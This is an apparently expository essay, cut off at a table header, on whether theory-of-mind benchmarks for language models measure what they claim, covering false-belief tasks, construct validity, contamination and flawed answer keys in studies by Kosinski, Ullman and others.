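# Construct validity of theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models

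## What a theory-of-mind test asks, and what would make it valid

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions to others, and to use them to explain or predict what they do. A man who watches his flatmate walk to the fridge and thinks "she doesn't know I finished the milk" is using it. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since the early 1980s, usually with a short story and a few questions about the people in it. Computer scientists now give similar tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions and a rule for scoring the answers.

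Models often score well on these tests, but researchers disagree about what the scores show. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues concluded from such tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4 had "a very advanced level" of theory of mind, while other researchers doubted that the tasks could support any such claim (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*). The dispute is about construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended ability.

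Validity matters in practice because people now bring chatbots problems that require theory of mind, such as how to teach, persuade or repair a misunderstanding. Someone who asks a chatbot how his sister will take bad news is relying on its judgement about one particular mind. If the model earned its benchmark score by recognising famous stories, the score gives him no reason to trust the answer. Few users read benchmark papers, so the scores probably influence them indirectly, through the confidence of developers and journalists who read them. A faulty benchmark can also make a capable model look incapable.

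### One story and its questions

The best-known item is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back.

The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer to this belief question is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Two control questions check that the child followed the events, and neither requires reasoning about anyone's mind. The reality question is where the marble is now (in the box), and the memory question is where it was at the beginning (in the basket). If a child gets both controls right but still says that Sally will look in the box, the mistake is unlikely to come from failing to follow the story. If the child also gets the controls wrong, the experimenter can conclude very little from the wrong belief answer.

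A story like this, in which a character's belief differs from reality, is a false-belief task. A child can pass this task by always naming the old location, so researchers add a true-belief control, a matched story in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble. In that story Sally will look in the box, so a child who always names the old location gets it wrong. Someone who guesses randomly between the two locations gets the false-belief question right half the time, but gets both stories right only a quarter of the time.

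Questions can also be about what one character thinks another character thinks. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it depends only on what Sally thinks. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. In the basic story both answers are the basket, so the second-order question adds nothing. For it to add something, the story has to change, for example by having Sally watch the move through a window without Anne noticing.

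| What Sally sees | Where will Sally look? | Where is the marble now? | Where was it at first? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she is away | Basket | Box | Basket | Basket |
| The move, in Anne's presence | Box | Box | Basket | Box |
| The move, through a window, unnoticed by Anne | Box | Box | Basket | Basket |

A test taker who answers "basket" to everything except the reality question gets full marks in the top row. Comparing the rows is the only way to tell whether the answers come from that habit or depend on what each character saw.

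### Where the task came from

Premack and Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978, as Leslie (1994) notes, for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. Their paper was about chimpanzees, and Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, retell an objection to it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. Suppose a chimpanzee correctly expects someone who wants food to look in the basket. It may be thinking about what that person believes, or it may know that the food is in the basket and expect hungry people to go where food is. These explanations make different predictions only when the person's belief is false, so a false belief makes the better test.

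Wimmer and Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment in 1983. According to their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while the character was away. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a simpler version, which became the standard Sally-Anne task, to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. The autistic children had more trouble with it than the comparison groups. Four-year-olds tend to pass the task, and younger children tend to fail.

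Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues write in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* that false-belief tasks were the gold standard in research on children for some 35 years. Bloom and German argued that the tasks do not deserve that role. Passing takes more than theory of mind, because the child must also follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look rather than where she should. Such abilities, which an item requires but is not meant to measure, are auxiliary demands.

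A control task can help measure how much the auxiliary demands matter by keeping them while removing the need to reason about minds. In the "false photograph" task, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Sally photographs the ball in its first place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Three-year-olds fail this task too, so their failure on Sally-Anne isn't reliable evidence that they don't understand belief. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief one, which points to a specific difficulty with beliefs. The two groups therefore give the same wrong answer on Sally-Anne for different reasons, which that test alone can't distinguish.

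Bloom and German still thought that passing the test was informative, and that it would be a major finding if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee did so. That seems right for test takers who have never come across the story, but a language model may have read it, along with many discussions of the correct answer.

### Construct validity and the evidence for it

The vocabulary for this kind of problem comes largely from Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct, in their definition, is "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is one, and so is theory of mind. (The definition covers people. Extending it to models requires, among other things, measurement invariance, the assumption that an item works the same way for both kinds of test taker.)

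An employer who finds that scores on a block-moving test predict factory output can use the test without invoking a construct. But when someone claims that a test measures an attribute nobody can observe directly, there is no single criterion to check the claim against. Cronbach and Meehl propose deriving predictions from the claim and testing them. In their example, a test X correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies support anxiety and count against ambition, because X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

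Psychologists sort such evidence into several kinds.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the range of situations the construct covers. It is a stricter standard than face validity, which requires only that a test look right at first sight. Theory-of-mind tests for children have long been weak on coverage. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Beaudoin and colleagues (2020), who found 220 measures for young children and divided theory of mind into seven areas: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication. Of these measures, 75.5% tested only beliefs.

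A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with measures of different constructs. Children's results on Sally-Anne should correlate more strongly with their results on other false-belief stories than with their vocabulary. Discriminant validity is a problem even for human tests. In *What is theory of mind?*, Navarro (2022) cites research suggesting that theory-of-mind tasks do not capture one unified ability and may partly reflect general intelligence.

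Cronbach and Meehl show how correlations of this sort put rough limits on what a test measures. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates at .60 with a laboratory task that partly reflects creativity, then .60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit on the share that does. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. This range is wide, but Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers should report a test's degree of validity, which is more useful than a bare verdict of "valid".

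Criterion validity means that scores predict relevant behaviour outside the test, either later (predictive validity) or at about the same time (concurrent validity). Bloom and German describe an experiment by O'Neill (1996) that illustrates such behaviour. Two-year-olds saw an attractive toy put on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent, and later asked the parent to fetch it. They named the toy and gestured towards it more often when the parent had not seen where it went. For a chatbot, a comparable behaviour would be to explain a decision more fully to a colleague who missed the meeting. A related idea, ecological validity, is the test's relevance to real-world settings.

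### From a score to an ability

Five further claims must all hold for a high benchmark score to support the claim that a model can reason about minds. Each can fail in a different way.

1. The labels are right. A wrong or ambiguous answer key breaks this link, because the score then measures agreement with the key. If one label in ten is wrong, a flawless reasoner scores 90%, and a model that scores 97% has somehow learned to agree with mistakes.
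2. The items are new to the test taker. Contamination breaks this link: the items, or close relatives of them, were in the model's training data, and the model may be recalling answers.
3. No easier process gives the answer. A shortcut breaks this link. It is a rule that works because of some regularity in the wording or structure of the items, such as "always name the old location".
4. The items sample the ability. Narrow coverage breaks this link, as when every story is about a moved object and the claim is about minds in general.
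5. The score generalises to other wordings, other tests of the same ability and behaviour outside the test. Dependence on one format breaks this link.

Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another. A model can still score well on correctly labelled items by memorising the answers, or on new items by applying one crude rule. Contamination and shortcuts raise scores, whereas wrong labels and auxiliary demands mostly lower the score of a test taker who has the ability. A middling score might therefore come from a good reasoner held back by a flawed test, or from a poor reasoner using a shortcut.

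For the problem of familiar items, Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a distinction about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with his test score, the test can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor one. The analogous check for a model is whether training that raises its benchmark score also improves how it deals with people. For the problem of easier processes, they recommended watching how test takers arrive at their answers. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores reflect the misreading rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

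They also cite an early failure close to the present subject. Researchers had measured "empathy" by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so a judge could do well without picking up anything about the particular person.

### Two criteria for a theory-of-mind task

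In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), Quesque and Rossetti reviewed the classic human tests and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state, and some do not require representing any mental state. Wang and colleagues report that, on Quesque and Rossetti's account, one of the most popular tests, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes, measures emotion recognition. Quesque and Rossetti set two conditions that a task must meet, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) restate in *FANTOM*, a benchmark built on conversations.

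The "non-merging" condition requires the mental state in question to differ from the test taker's own. If you and your brother both think the remote control is on the sofa, and someone asks where your brother thinks it is, "on the sofa" is correct, but you could have reached that answer by reporting your own belief. The true-belief version of Sally-Anne can therefore serve only as a control. The character doesn't need to hold a false belief; it is enough that they don't know something the test taker knows. Kim and colleagues use such characters. They give the model the whole conversation, including what others say while one character is out getting coffee, so the model has information that the absent character lacks.

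The "mentalizing" condition requires that no simpler process can explain success on the test. For example, someone who sees a laughing face and answers "joy" may just be matching a visual pattern. A language model might similarly answer correctly by matching words, so Kim and colleagues write wrong answers that share many words with the conversation to detect this.

This condition is hard to apply. The rule "name the place where the object was when the character last saw it" answers every first-order question in the table above. One could call this rule a shortcut, since it only needs a record of who was in the room when, and keeping that record (state tracking) involves no idea of belief. One could also say that keeping a separate record of what Sally has seen, and predicting her behaviour from it, is a large part of understanding her belief. Moved-object stories alone cannot settle which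 description is right. The rule fails if Anne lies to Sally about where the marble is, or if Sally works out its location from a noise, so a benchmark with such items could at least distinguish the rule from something more general.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes two things that researchers mean when they credit a model with theory of mind. One is that the model matches people's behaviour on the tests, and the other is that it matches the mental computations by which people produce that behaviour. Under the first definition, the last-seen rule is acceptable wherever it gives the answers that people give. Under the second, right answers are weak evidence until researchers know something about how the model reached them. Cronbach and Meehl had already pointed out that if one researcher counts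 only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same data can validate a test of aggression for one and refute it for the other. Psychologists have not settled their own terms either. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), Quesque, Apperly and colleagues brought together experts from several disciplines to propose a shared set of terms because usage was so inconsistent.

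### How language-model benchmarks do in general

Theory-of-mind benchmarks do not seem unusually careless for their field, judging by one survey of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, where the items came from, how it scored answers and what it claimed.

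Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and about a third gave a human baseline. About 35% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, which is the minimum needed to claim convergent validity. Around four in ten took items from earlier benchmarks, which makes contamination more likely. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

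Their eight recommendations fit the chain above fairly closely. Benchmark authors should define the phenomenon, measure its parts separately, and measure nothing else, for example by testing auxiliary skills on their own. The items should be a representative sample and include reworded variants, because models are sensitive to small changes of phrasing. Authors who reuse a dataset should report its known limits, and all authors should check for contamination and keep some items unpublished. They should also use statistics to compare models, analyse errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some other reason, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

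Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They find it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, though contamination is a likely factor in rising scores. Its validity as a measure of logical reasoning is less clear. Validity depends on how broad the claim is, and the same is true of a set of Sally-Anne stories, which may be a decent test of whether a model can answer questions about moved objects but a poor test of whether it reasons about minds.

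The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, averaging .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The reviewers also worked mainly from what papers report about themselves. A paper can define its terms, give a human baseline and defend its validity at length, yet still have errors in its answer key that can only be found by reading the items.

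## Classic false-belief stories and the problem of familiar test items

The classic false-belief stories are short, so anyone can check their answer keys. But they are famous, so a language model's training data probably includes many retellings with the right answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as likely that GPT-4's training data included the test sets from earlier theory-of-mind research. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the data.

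### How familiarity can raise a score

The simplest form of contamination is a verbatim copy of a test item in the training data. If the data contain the Sally-Anne story followed by "Sally will look in the basket", a model can reproduce the answer from memory. Changing the names and objects may be enough to reveal this kind of memorization.

A paraphrase of a familiar test item is harder to detect than a verbatim copy. A model trained on the Sally-Anne story might be tested on one in which Maria leaves her phone in a drawer and her brother then moves it to a coat pocket. If the model matches Maria with Sally and the drawer with the basket, it can reuse the original answer. Changing the names won't reveal this, because the model has in effect learned a pattern that doesn't depend on them.

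A familiar plot is the hardest kind of familiarity to detect. A model can learn a stock answer from many examples without storing any particular item: when someone puts an object away, leaves, and returns after someone else has moved it, they think it is still in the first place. Rewording a test item will not reveal this stock answer if the plot stays the same, so detecting it requires a story that resembles Sally-Anne but has a different correct answer.

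### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid stories that the models had seen in training by using new ones. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models' training data predates September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have seen these exact stories. An early version of GPT-3, davinci-001, solved about 40% of the forty tasks, its successor davinci-002 solved 70%, and davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, solved about 90%.

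Twenty of the tasks follow the Sally-Anne plot. The other twenty use the "unexpected contents" or "Smarties" task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer devised in 1987. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, doesn't open it, and reads the label. The reader knows the bag contains popcorn but should expect Sam to believe it contains chocolate.

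Kosinski posted seven versions of the paper between February 2023 and November 2024. The later ones, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, use a much harder test, with eight scenarios per task. One is the false-belief story, and three are true-belief controls that change it as little as possible. In these, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag and she believes it. The other four repeat these scenarios with popcorn and chocolate swapped, in case the model is biased toward one of the words. In the controls for the Sally-Anne tasks, the character watches the move, hears about it, or comes back to an object that has not been moved.

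After each scenario, the model completes two sentences in separate runs, one about what the bag really contains and one about what Sam tells a friend she has found. To solve a task, the model must get all 16 completions right.

Someone who picked one of the two nouns at random would solve a task once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. That figure overstates the test's difficulty a little, because the sentences about the real contents are easy. A model that always gets those right and guesses Sam's belief would solve a task once in 2⁸, or 256, attempts, which is an average of 0.16 tasks out of forty. Luck therefore can't explain a pass rate of even 20%. A model that always names the label would solve no tasks, because it gets the belief right in only half of the scenarios.

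Under this rule, davinci-002 solved 5% of the tasks, and davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20% each. The smaller and older models solved none. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% (18 of the 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 12 of the 20 Sally-Anne tasks). *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the journal version, gives the same headline rates. Kosinski reports a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84% for GPT-4, although 30 successes out of 40 would normally give a wider interval of roughly 60% to 86%.

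He also says that GPT-4 performs as well as six-year-old children, whose average he takes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. The comparison is loose because, as he acknowledges, scoring is usually more lenient in studies of children. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of single sentences right would solve 72% of the tasks, while one that got 90% right would solve fewer than one in five. So the difference between GPT-4 and its predecessors on any one sentence may be much smaller than their scores of 75% and 20% suggest.

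The controls show that GPT-4's answers depend on details of the story. Kosinski found the same when he gave it the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would report popcorn. Its prediction began to shift towards chocolate once the text mentioned the false label, and settled on chocolate when the text said that Sam doesn't look inside.

A model that followed a rule such as "name the label unless Sam has looked inside or somebody has told her" would still pass all eight scenarios. This rule, like the last-seen rule for Sally-Anne, could count as a shortcut or as a substantial part of understanding belief.

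Kosinski hypothesizes that something like theory of mind may emerge because models train on language full of people with false beliefs, and he points out that children seem to learn from such stories too. He does not claim that the models had never seen tasks like his, but he argues that even a model that had would need such an ability to adapt a remembered answer to the controls. It would certainly need more than recall. But if exposure is how the ability arises, the important question is how far the learning carries over to stories that depart from the usual plot, and his controls depart from it only in a few fixed ways.

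### Ullman's alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) responded to the first preprint in the month it appeared. He altered two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had solved, each in four ways that should change the answer.

In one altered version of the story, the bag is transparent, so anyone can see what is in it. It holds popcorn and no chocolate, but the label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. Asked to complete a sentence about what she believes the bag is full of, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

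Another alteration changes "in" to "on". John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a box and a basket. John puts the cat on the basket and goes to school. Mark then moves it onto the box and goes to work. John comes back, enters the room and looks around. He doesn't know what happened while he was away, but the cat is in plain view on the box. GPT-3.5 nevertheless assigned a 97% probability to John thinking that the cat is on the basket.

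GPT-3.5 also failed the other six variations. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam cannot read, 97% when a friend she believes has already told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. In the cat story, it gave the basket, the cat's original location, 94% when both containers are transparent and 97% when Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat. In the last variation, Ullman kept the original events but asked where Mark thinks the cat is. The model gave the basket 99%, even though Mark put the cat in the box himself.

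The question about Mark is probably the most damaging of the eight. It only requires recognizing that the question is about the other man, with no need to know about glass or imagine what is in view. A stock answer of "the first place" would produce this error.

Some of Ullman's results are less clear-cut. When he asked where Mark will *look* for the cat, the model was almost evenly split, giving the basket 54% and the box 43%. In the transparent-bag story, he also had it complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, and it favoured the right answer, popcorn, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported an error on this sentence as well, but Ullman later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had flipped the model's answer to chocolate. The effect of the extra space is further evidence that GPT-3.5 was fragile, but it also means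 that a single probability from a single wording should be given little weight.

Ullman gives no overall failure rate and argues that he doesn't need one. Suppose a machine gets a hundred multiplication problems such as 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to average the results and report 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that the machine memorised the multiplication table without learning the method.

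Kosinski replied that Ullman chose two tasks out of forty, so his examples cannot show how often the model fails. He also argued that failures don't prove an ability is absent, just as seeing many white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones. Finally, a test taker can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as when poor children got an intelligence-test item wrong because they didn't know the word "regatta". Kosinski suggested that GPT-3.5 might similarly not have understood what "transparent" implies.

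Kosinski is right that a few failures don't establish how often a model fails, and that a wrong answer needs as much explaining as a correct one. His swan argument is weaker. Ullman was disputing the claim that GPT-3.5 has a general ability, and a few simple failures are strong evidence against that claim even if their frequency is unknown. Kosinski's revised test later supported much of Ullman's criticism. Two of its controls, in which Sam looks inside or hears the truth from someone she believes, closely resemble Ullman's alterations. Rewriting the stories lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. The same changes lowered GPT-4's score only from 95% to 75%. On this evidence, Ullman was right about the model he tested, but his conclusion applies only partly to GPT-4.

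### Why a transparent container misleads models

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's unconscious cues.) They systematically applied Ullman's kinds of alteration to the stories Kosinski had used, then gave the altered versions to the models as fill-in-the-blank questions. When the unexpected-contents stories had a transparent container, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time.

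The models scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so something was biasing them towards the wrong answer. This was true even of GPT-4, which had done so well on Kosinski's battery.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested how models' answers change when a story states inferences that readers would otherwise have to make themselves. In their stories, Anna might find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They listed the inferences this requires, such as that Anna can see the ice cream and that she recognises it, and added them to the text one at a time. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times per model.

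| Text of the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Text adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
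| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

These results don't support Kosinski's guess about vocabulary, since explaining "transparent" made no difference. Stating that Anna recognises the contents did help GPT-4. The bottom two rows test other explanations for that gain. Naming the label instead of the contents keeps the sentence the same length, and "visualises" keeps a reference to Anna's mind, but neither helped nearly as much.

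Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does something more sophisticated than match surface patterns, though less robust than human theory of mind. They argue that resemblance to the familiar task cannot explain the improvement, because the story with the extra sentence is no closer to that task than the story without it. Their evidence seems to support the claim about robustness better than the claim about sophistication. The extra sentence, "She recognises what is inside", comes close to stating what Anna believes, so the model only has to connect her delight with the ice cream. A model that needs this sentence can use a belief once it has one, but has trouble inferring what a person knows from what she sees. That inference is a central part of theory of mind, so it is hard to dismiss as an auxiliary demand.

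People may also find the transparent-container version hard. Pi and colleagues note that human participants did relatively badly on it in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024). If people do find it hard, the alteration isn't trivial, and a model's failure on it is weaker evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

### What each check for contamination can show

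Writing new items is the most direct safeguard. If researchers write them after a model's training data has been collected and keep them offline, the model cannot have memorised them. But new items help little if their plot is familiar. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to Kosinski. They argue that a convincing test would need stories built on radically different patterns from those in the published literature.

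New items can also become familiar to models. Kosinski and Ullman both published their stories, so later models may have trained on them. Ullman gave this risk as a reason for not releasing a program that generates alterations, since a model could learn from its output to pass every variation without researchers understanding any better what it had learned. In a footnote, he apologises to future researchers for publishing even his eight alterations.

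Altered items can detect a stock answer because they keep the familiar plot but change the correct answer. Pang and colleagues propose using a transparent container for this. They suspect that developers trained newer models specifically on theory-of-mind tasks, because performance jumped suddenly, and they suggest that a model has probably had such training if it attributes a false belief to a character when the container is transparent. Pi and colleagues' experiment makes that inference doubtful, since a model can also fail because it doesn't connect seeing with recognising. The best altered items, such as Ullman's question about Mark, are easy for people to answer and require no extra knowledge. Success on these items also becomes ambiguous once the alterations are public.

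The remaining method is to search the training data. This is impossible for GPT-4 and most commercial models, but some developers publish their data. An exact-match search can then determine whether the data contains a particular story. Finding the story doesn't prove that the model relied on it, but a researcher could compare scores on stories that were found with scores on those that weren't. Paraphrases are easy to miss, and a plot has no fixed wording to search for.

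Open models allow other tests that address the plot problem more directly. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tests Olmo2 and Pythia, two families of open models whose developers also release snapshots from different stages of training. It uses 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or does not. Some passages end with a phrase like "Dave thinks the book is in the", and others with one like "Dave looks for the book in the".

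Wording strongly affected the models' answers. At the end of the main stage of training, the two larger Olmo2 models scored above chance on the false-belief passages when the text contained a verb such as "thinks", but below chance when it didn't. These verbs also made the models more likely to name the old location even when Dave had watched the move. Word choice also affected answers about the character who moved the object, who always knows where it is. When asked about this character, the largest Olmo2 model tended towards the old location if the *other* character had missed the move, an error much like GPT-3.5's about Mark.

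In a story about a moved object, the word "thinks" seems to work partly as a cue for the false-belief answer. This would make sense if writers mostly mention what someone thinks when that person is wrong. Some of Ullman's figures fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 gave the basket 99% when he asked what Mark thinks and 54% when he asked where Mark will look. Rivière and colleagues did not trace the effect to particular training texts, so its origin is still a guess. Further training after the main stage improved the largest model's answers to false-belief passages without "thinks".

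### Newly written alterations in 2026

Ullman's stories had been online for three years by 2026, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote a new story for each of his eight alterations in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested the new stories on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which are recent reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

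A fully correct answer with a correct explanation earned 2 points. An explanation that came close earned 1, as did an answer the model changed when questioned further, and an incorrect explanation earned 0. The researchers divided these points by two, so scores run from 0 to 1. The table averages the scores for the two questions on each story. It has seven rows because the researchers report no scores for the eighth alteration, the question about the person who moved the object.

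| New story | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box with toys inside | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Driver who cannot read the road sign | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Friend reveals what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character filled and labelled the box himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flower moved from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
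| Flower moved from on a chest to on a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character hears about the move by phone | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These models had little trouble with five of the seven alterations, including two that had badly misled GPT-3.5, the see-through box and the self-written label. On those five, Claude made no mistakes with reasoning and averaged 0.7 without it. de Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning that they find the right path more reliably, but doesn't give them a new kind of ability.

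That is plausible, but the sample is tiny. There is only one story per alteration, so a single odd sentence can decide the result for that alteration. Half marks also don't always mean the same thing. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it himself. Claude without reasoning said Jake would believe his own false label, but withdrew the answer when the researchers asked "Why?", and got a point. The question may have given it a hint. The researchers asked it only of models whose reasoning they couldn't read well enough, so the scores are not strictly comparable across models.

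The failures on the aquarium and suitcase stories look like the best evidence of a stock answer. In the suitcase story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back and enters the room, where, according to the answer key, he sees the flower on the suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude went through the events correctly, called the story "a classic false belief task", and concluded that Adu will look on the chest.

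De Haan and colleagues doubt that the models were only matching a pattern, because that would not explain their success on other tasks. They suggest that the two stories require the reader to picture the room, which people do without noticing but a language model has to work out in words.

A simpler possibility is that the answer key is wrong, or at least that the text doesn't support it. In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John looks around the room, but the new version omits that sentence. It keeps the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and it asks where he will *look for* the flower, which suggests that he hasn't spotted it yet. A careful reader could reasonably answer "on the chest". The intended answer requires assuming that the suitcase is visible from the door and that Adu glances that way before he starts looking. The aquarium story has the same gap.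 Ullman's original story with transparent containers had it too, but he reports that GPT-3.5 still failed when he added that John carefully looks around.

Some of the other new items have problems too. The driver who can't read the sign can't tell which road leads to Leiden, so the text doesn't determine which way he will turn. Ullman's story about a Sam who cannot read has a similar problem, because she has no reason to expect either popcorn or chocolate. Another question states that Jake is delighted to find the box and then asks "True/False?". DeepSeek R1's reasoning alternated between treating this as a claim to judge and treating it as a fact of the story.

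Claude's remark about a classic task is therefore hard to interpret. Claude may have recognised the plot and given a stock answer without attending to the details. But its summary also gives a reason from the story, that Adu doesn't know the flower has moved, and written reasoning need not reflect how a model reached its answer. Two simple experiments would help to separate these explanations. One would restore the sentence in which the character looks around the room. The other would ask a few dozen people where Adu will look, since de Haan and colleagues give no human results for their new stories.

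## ToMi and its mislabelled and ambiguous questions

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi, which became one of the most widely used theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models. A program generates its stories about moved objects by filling in a few sentence templates, so the same mistake can recur in hundreds of them. Researchers have since found that some questions are labelled with the wrong answer and that some stories don't give enough information to answer the question.

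### How the program writes a story

ToMi improves on ToM-bAbI, an earlier set of generated stories. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) used those earlier stories to test neural networks with an added memory store. All the networks failed, and their accuracy fell notably when the researchers inserted random sentences at test time.

The earlier stories were formulaic, and a network trained on thousands of them can learn the formula. Suppose the fourth sentence has someone leaving in every false-belief story and someone moving an object in every true-belief story. The network can then get every answer from the fourth sentence alone, and a random extra sentence will cause it to make mistakes.

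Le and colleagues tried to remove such patterns by randomising the order of events. Their program picks two rooms, an object, two containers and two characters. The characters' names vary between stories, but the pseudo-code calls them Sally and Anne. Both enter the first room, and a sentence states which container the object is in. The story then follows one of two plans. In the shorter one, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves, in random order, so Sally sees the move in about half the stories. In the longer one, Sally leaves and later enters one of the two rooms, and Anne can move the object before, between or after those events. If Sally's entry comes last, Anne sometimes leaves before it.

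The program then adds distractors at random points. A third character may enter one of the rooms and may leave again, and up to two sentences state that someone likes or hates an object or container. The program sorts the stories into true belief, false belief and second-order false belief, and discards the surplus until it has equal numbers of each.

*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the complete story below, along with who perceives each event. The story comes from a corrected version of ToMi, which adds two sentences to the original. The faulty grammar comes from the templates, which ignore plurals.

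| Sentence | Function | Who perceives it |
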